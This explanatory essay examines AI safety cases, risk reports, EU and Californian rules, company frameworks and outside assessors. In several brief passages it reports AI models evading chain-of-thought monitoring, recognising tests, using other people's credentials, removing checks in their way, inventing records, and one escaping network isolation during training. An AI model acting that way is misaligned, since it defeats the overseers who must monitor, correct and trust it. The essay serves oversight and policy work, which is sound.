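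Habli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, suggest that researchers first establish what people need from a safety case, then explain step by step how writing one is supposed to meet those needs, and only then choose ways to measure whether it does. Without that explanation, a researcher who finds that a safety case failed can't tell whether the method was wrong or people used it badly.

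Making the arguments more formal may not help. Patrick Graydon, a NASA researcher, surveyed proposals to write safety arguments in formal logic and doubted that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. One of his concerns was that fewer people would be able to read the result. Formal logic also wouldn't remove most of the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found. For example, adding the false premise "if somebody has specified the training, its design is valid" would make the flight-training argument logically valid.

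A controlled experiment could test whether structured arguments help readers find faults. Researchers would plant the same faults in a diagram and in ordinary prose, randomly assign readers to one or the other, and count the faults each group finds. Greenwell and colleagues planned a similar trial of their list of fallacies. Students and professional engineers would mark the faulty arguments in a set, and the researchers would compare their results with those of a control group. Even a clear success would not show that the list prevents accidents.

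The evidence that safety cases make systems safer is therefore thin, but there is much better evidence that they can fail, including quite detailed evidence of how.

### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects AI companies to write bad safety cases. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that they should publish the evidence about risk instead. A *risk report* in his sense would cover:

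- incidents, such as security breaches and cases of a model misbehaving;
- whether the company kept its safety commitments, and how well they worked;
- what employees think about present and future risks;
- risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out.

The report wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about how large the risk is. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review it and comment on whether the company had removed anything important before publication.

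Greenblatt worries mainly that writing a safety case puts researchers in the wrong frame of mind, because it asks them to argue that a model is safe, and that the argument will be shaped to make the company look good. He thinks the effect is worse because the company very likely wouldn't stop if the argument failed. He also points out that people disagree widely about the risks of powerful AI, and that evidence is useful to all of them, while a safety case mostly helps those who already share its assumptions.

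Greenblatt considers a serious objection to his own proposal: it takes the burden of proof off developers. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. Without enough evidence to settle the question, a company would naturally be expected to stop if it had to show that its model is safe, but could go ahead if critics had to show that the model is dangerous. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers. But he doubts that pointing out a poor safety case would be enough to make anyone take strong action, and he expects employees to look less hard for evidence of risk if their task is to argue for safety.

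Researchers who write AI safety cases reply that the work improves their thinking. Joshua Clymer, who led the writing of the 2024 framework, expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from this improvement. While working on them, he began to consider failures too rare to show up in tests. For example, one copy of a model might turn against people and then persuade other copies with the same argument that had persuaded it. This led him to think that developers might need several models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Buhl and colleagues also argue that an explicit argument lets people see how a change in the evidence affects the conclusion.

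Clymer and Greenblatt disagree less than they seem to. Clymer agrees that risk reports are the better approach in the near term, partly because safety cases take more work. Greenblatt would accept a safety case inside a risk report, provided the report also criticises it. A reader commenting on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* adds that companies would have a stronger reason to write good safety cases if a regulator really evaluated them and had the legal power to stop work it found questionable.

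The Nimrod example supports Greenblatt's view of incentives, since the people who wrote and approved the aircraft's safety case already believed it was safe. But it also shows the limits of his remedy. BAE Systems' reports recorded H73 as unresolved, but this made no difference because the people responsible for checking the reports did not read them properly. A risk report can go unread in the same way, and it can also omit risks. Anthropic's first Risk Report was 104 pages long, and the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* still proposed adding a section on "Risks Not Considered".

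Greenblatt's compromise seems better than either document alone. The evidence makes it harder for an author to leave out bad news, and the argument commits the company to a claim that the evidence might contradict. Someone who had to defend the claim "no fire hazard remains open" would have had trouble explaining H73.

### Arguments that come too late

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's complaint accurately describes bad safety cases, which safety engineers call "paper safety". In their field, writing a safety case is supposed to mean collecting evidence about risks throughout a system's development. They think AI researchers have adopted the document without adopting this process.

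One criticism of AI safety cases is that they mostly justify a finished model, when they should guide its development. Clymer and colleagues, for example, wrote their framework for decisions about whether to deploy a model. By then the developer has already chosen the training data and the model's design. An argument begun earlier might have led the developer to remove information about weapons from the training data, or to reconsider a new design whose reasoning people can't read.

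Feakins and colleagues illustrate the process with a model that might help someone make weapons. Its training data is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant, so the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then has to accept the remaining risks, including that training on human feedback has made the model more likely to flatter its users. Each step responds to a weakness in the one before, and a record of the steps lets a reviewer ask why the developer stopped where it did.

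They also argue that researchers can't cite the record of other industries to justify AI safety cases while leaving out the practices behind that record. This is a fair point about consistency, but it is less damaging than it sounds because the evidence for that record is weak.

The Nimrod safety case supports their view about timing. It covered an aircraft designed in the 1960s and modified in the 1970s and 1980s. Haddon-Cave agreed with two York engineers that it is counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case an old system should have had when it was new. The engineers recommended looking for hazards and deciding which ones need action first. The same advice would suit a company that has already trained a model and must now decide what to do with it.

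AI researchers had partly anticipated the criticism. Clymer and colleagues noted that their framework could also apply to decisions about whether to continue training a model. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the rest of a system's life, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues find these discussions inadequate, and they object to having a separate safety case for each stage because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. But they recognise that AI researchers have developed rigorous tests and aren't trying to write documents that merely confirm what a company wants to hear.

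Since AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, they can't finish the safety argument before training. Feakins and colleagues' example covers just two hazards and draws its evidence from existing research, so it doesn't show how well the process would work for a real model. Feakins and colleagues are right that the argument should start before training, but developers will still need to thoroughly assess the finished model.

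### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can use these questions to look for the faults described above:

| Question | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Which hazards are still open, and who accepted them? | Approving unfinished work, as with H73 |
| Has everyone who approved the argument read the evidence? | Approval on the strength of a presentation |
| What do the people who operate the system think is missing? | Leaving out the people who know it best |
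| Is the system's good record from before or after its last major change? | Assuming that it is "safe anyway" |
| Who had to argue that the system is unsafe, and how did the author reply? | Confirmation bias |
| How many analyses did the author run, and what did the others show? | Reporting only favourable results |
| Would the claim be any weaker without this piece of evidence? | Irrelevant reasons |
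| How hard did anyone search for other hazards? | Treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety |
| What could go wrong between parts that each work properly? | Fallacious composition |
| Does each important word keep the same meaning throughout? | Misleading language |
| What would the company have done if the argument had failed? | A safety case that could not have changed the decision |
| Which design or training decision did the argument change? | An argument written too late |

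## What developers and regulators require before deployment

The European Union and California both require developers of the most capable AI models to document how they deal with severe risks, but neither makes them wait for a regulator to accept their safety argument before releasing a model. The company decides when to release, and a reviewer who questions its argument may have no power to delay the release.

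### The European Union

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that offer general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules apply to new models from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

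The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains most of the detail. Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its safety chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

A company that signs writes a Model Report for each such model and sends it to the EU's AI Office. Among other things, the report has to cover:

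- how the developer intends the model to behave, which GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* traces to the Code's Measure 7.1;
- why the remaining risks are acceptable, and with what safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems;
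- the results of the tests and how the testers elicited the model's abilities.

The Code therefore asks for some assumptions, and its clause about conditions comes close to asking for the ones the justification depends on. But a "condition under which the justification would no longer hold" sounds like a future event, such as a supplier's update to the coding agent, and an assumption can also be false from the start. If the checker never noticed half of the agent's serious actions, no later event made the argument fail, so an author could leave the checker out of the list without breaking the rule. The Code also doesn't require anyone to test whether a listed condition already exists.

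Under the Code's fourth commitment, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might write its policy to fit both the Code and California's law.

OpenAI applies these rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, a riskier use or a serious incident, has materially undermined the justification. Every six months, it also decides whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. In that review, it won't consider an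 update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

The exception for unchanged capabilities is too broad. Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters did not change its models' capabilities, but they invalidated an assumption that any argument about misuse would rely on. A company in that position would have to update its report once it knew about the gap, but the six-monthly check might not lead anyone to look for it.

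### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and describes how much outsiders were involved in it. The Act doesn't require an audit. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

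*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to consider appropriate steps is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause training if a model evades monitoring in more than 5% of tests.

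ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can punish a company for relying on a false assumption, but only after the harm has occurred.

### How much the companies' frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI examined how specific the frameworks are. In December 2025 they scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded supporting quotations and their reasoning for each score. One criterion is whether a company states the assumptions that its *assurance processes*, such as safety cases, depend on.

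Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, including assurance processes | 21% | 54% |
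| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |

The study measured the companies' written commitments. A company may do more or less than it promises, and a low score doesn't show that its models are dangerous. The scores also involve judgement, and the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But at least one company had already made each of the commitments in the last column, so companies can't claim that nobody could do better yet.

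Two of the gaps matter especially for finding assumptions. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they did not already know about, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Without a measurable limit, a reviewer can't work out how wrong an assumption would have to be before it mattered. The coding-agent company could work this out because it had set a limit of two serious actions a year.

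Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measurable level of risk with a measurable standard for safeguards. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can break into 10% of a set of test systems, its filters will block 99% of requests for help with hacking. The developer would then have to argue that 99% is enough, and critics could challenge that argument before anyone built the model.

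Several companies instead measure their risk against their competitors'. Suppose two developers each promise to add no more risk than the other already has added. If one lowers its standards, the other can follow, and neither has broken its promise.

### What stops a release at the three leading developers

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate". According to the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

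A developer may still release a model that has dangerous capabilities. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. It said it had held back an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Whether OpenAI releases a model therefore depends mainly on whether it finds its own argument about safeguards convincing. That argument was somewhat weaker for GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

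OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply earlier, during reinforcement learning, and don't cover deployment. OpenAI wrote that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the practices. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. They should keep the chain of thought away from automated graders, attack their own sandboxes using models from the training run, and store agents' records where nobody can alter them. Each practice protects an assumption that failed or weakened in 2026. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines.

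OpenAI's account of 18 November describes stage-by-stage safety reviews, which partly address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that safety cases come too late. The account is weaker on independence, because it states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group but does not specify what happens if nobody asks for a review.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), called for an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. High-risk cases went to the board and to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3 of the policy instead relies on published Risk Reports, whose claims outsiders can dispute. METR disputed one, but its disagreement could not block a model's release.

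Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closest to making a safety case a condition of release. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, a review body must find its safety case adequate before general release. The review bodies named in *All the lab's AI safety plans* are all councils within Google or Google DeepMind. The company's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro states many of its assumptions, but outside reviewers still had to ask what observation would invalidate the case.

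### Proposals for common thresholds

In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and be required to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

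The thresholds need a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests *perplexity* alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in place i, then

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)**

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as a uniform guess among eight options.

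Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute and track it over many generations of models, but comparing different companies' models is harder because they may split the same text into different tokens. Suppose one model treats "seashore" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, so its perplexity on that word is 16. Another model splits the word into "sea" and "shore" and gives each part a probability of 1/4. The whole word still has a probability of 1/16, but the perplexity is 4. Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, provided they all used the same text.

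A model can become more capable without predicting text any better, for example by learning to reason in steps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged this limitation and the difficulty of comparing laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A rule based only on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would work only if models with similar perplexity were similarly dangerous, which is probably false. Much of the evidence about a model's danger would therefore have to come from the other evaluations.

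InfoCom adds that OpenAI's text does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. A few hours before OpenAI published it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation on how fast companies develop the most advanced systems. Legislation could provide the enforcement that a voluntary agreement lacks.

OpenAI says it wants common standards because a cautious company loses ground to its rivals. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories were being as careful. The argument is sound, but it is also a reason to doubt voluntary promises, including OpenAI's own.

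### How Britain licenses a nuclear plant

In Britain, every nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions, and breaking one is an offence. Condition 23 requires the safety case to identify the limits within which the plant is safe, and these become *operating rules* that the operator must follow. For instance, if the argument assumes that a coolant stays below a certain temperature, the operator may not run the plant with the coolant above that temperature.

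Other conditions require the operator to consult a nuclear safety committee and to tell the regulator if it intends to reject the committee's advice. They also let the regulator require its consent before a new plant moves from one stage of commissioning to the next, and order an operator to shut a process down. By comparison, OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice with oversight only from the company's own board.

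An AI regulator could copy nuclear regulators by turning assumptions into operating rules, but only for some assumptions. A company can record an agent's permissions and stop the agent automatically if they change, but nobody has a way to measure whether a model behaves the same in use as in tests. Reactors also change more slowly than AI models. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months.

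### What a formal assessment could demand

A pre-deployment assessment for AI could combine the nuclear licence's structure with the methods for finding and testing assumptions. The developer would submit six things, and the assessor could refuse approval if any of them was inadequate:

| Part | What the developer submits | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | The model version, users, tasks, tools, permissions and every route by which people reach the model | A route or tool is missing |
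| Argument | Numbered steps from the evidence to a claim that could be false | A step does not follow, even granting the assumptions |
| Assumption register | Each assumption, the steps that use it, its owner, its signpost and how far it can be wrong | A load-bearing assumption has no owner or no limit |
| Tests | For each load-bearing assumption, a test that could have gone against it, with every run reported | The remaining doubt is above the limit |
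| Independent challenge | An outsider's strongest case that the system is unsafe, with the developer's reply | An unanswered objection would change the decision |
| Conditions that end approval | Events and measurements that suspend use, and the person who must act on them | That person would not receive the information or lacks the power to act |

The hardest entry in the coding agent's register is line 10, which assumes that the agent behaves the same when it can tell it is being tested. The company can tolerate only about 1% doubt about this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, explains why no single test is likely to reduce the doubt that far. Fixed tests cover only known failures, and a model may recognise them. Watching real work avoids artificial tasks, but monitors miss things, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done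 next. OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt. This search can't prove that no failures remain, but it has found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that were in the way and inventing records to replace lost ones.

On line 10, OpenAI also found that models that often think about what an evaluator is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which was unexpected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use. An assessor can therefore put some trust in tests when they are used to rank models, but much less when they are used to estimate how often a model will fail.

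When a test can't settle whether an assumption holds, the assessor can narrow the operating context instead of refusing approval, so that safety depends less on that assumption. If the coding agent may only propose changes, and a person has to approve each one, the company can accept much more doubt about line 10. It then has to add a new assumption to the register, that the person reads what they approve, and test it by including some deliberately bad changes among the proposals.

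The conditions that end approval should include numbers fixed in advance. The coding-agent company claims at most one serious unauthorised action a year. It might decide to withdraw the agent if it sees two within a quarter. At exactly one a year, the expected number in a quarter is λ = 0.25, and if the actions are independent, the chance of two or more is

**1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) ≈ 2.6%**

Over four quarters the company would have about a 10% chance of withdrawing an agent that was only just meeting its claim, which seems acceptable. If line 10 were false and the agent took a hundred serious actions a year, the second serious action would come after about a week on average. The rule depends on someone noticing these actions, and it can't undo the first two, so irreversible actions need a stricter rule.

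Someone also has to be able to stop the system quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, after which staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm or pause the work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

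### Who would do the challenging

OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors show how hard it is to make assessments independent. On 12 September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

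The work is useful. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests. These reviews give an assessor a very good start on listing the assumptions that a safety argument depends on.

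But the assessors have much less access than an employee would. They can't read internal Slack messages, and they can talk only to certain people. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They had their own dispute with OpenAI, but they had also worked there and knew what an assessor would need to see.

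Secrecy limits what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

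Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a filter's weak points in detail would help people get around it. But most assumptions can be published without revealing anything sensitive. For example, a company can publish its assumption that its test tasks match real ones, along with the test of that assumption and the result, without revealing how it trained the model. A regulator could read the full file and publish the register with only the dangerous details removed.

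Qualified assessors are also scarce. Apollo's assessment will take 24 person-months for four claims at one company. One such assessment a year for each of the twelve developers in the framework study would occupy 24 people full time. If each developer released three models a year and needed a new assessment for each, the work would occupy 72 people. The EU's Code calls for outside evaluators to test most models with systemic risk, but allows for the shortage by exempting a company that has searched and found nobody qualified.

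The shortage of assessors also makes it harder for them to stay independent. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. If every developer paid a fee into a common fund and a regulator chose the assessor, that would remove part of the conflict of interest, but the shortage would remain because assessors take years to train.

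### What an assessment would cost

Formal assessment would be too slow to keep up with new models if the assessor started again with each one. A four-month assessment that began when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra would have ended in January 2027, after GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced it. The developer could instead carry over the parts of the argument that don't depend on the model, such as the isolation of its test environment, and list what has changed. The assessor would then retest only the assumptions that the changes affect. OpenAI warns that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next, which limits how much work this would save.

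The safeguards that the safety argument relies on are also expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers, and that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. A company might incur these costs even without an assessment, because they come from running models more safely. Being less careful also costs money. After a model in training got round its network isolation on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An outside assessor might not have found the faulty setting beforehand, but looking for it would have cost far less than the halt.

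The risk of false reassurance is hard to measure. There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and an official approval could make people less careful than an unapproved document would. For example, a company that buys an approved model might connect it to its email and customer records, assuming that the regulator had considered that use. An approval should therefore name the tools and permissions that the assessor examined, and expire on a fixed date or at the first material change.

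For most AI products, an assessment on this scale would be excessive. The coding-agent company could fill in its own register in a few days and have a colleague challenge it. The case for outside approval is strong when a model has reached a threshold that its own developer calls dangerous and a failure could kill many people or be irreversible. In such cases, the EU already requires the developer to write most of the safety argument. The developer would also have to test the argument's assumptions, give an outsider enough access to challenge them, and let someone else refuse the release.

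A regulator could begin by requiring only the assumption register. The register needs few assessors and reveals few secrets, and customers could see from any blanks in its test results column which assumptions they would have to take on trust.
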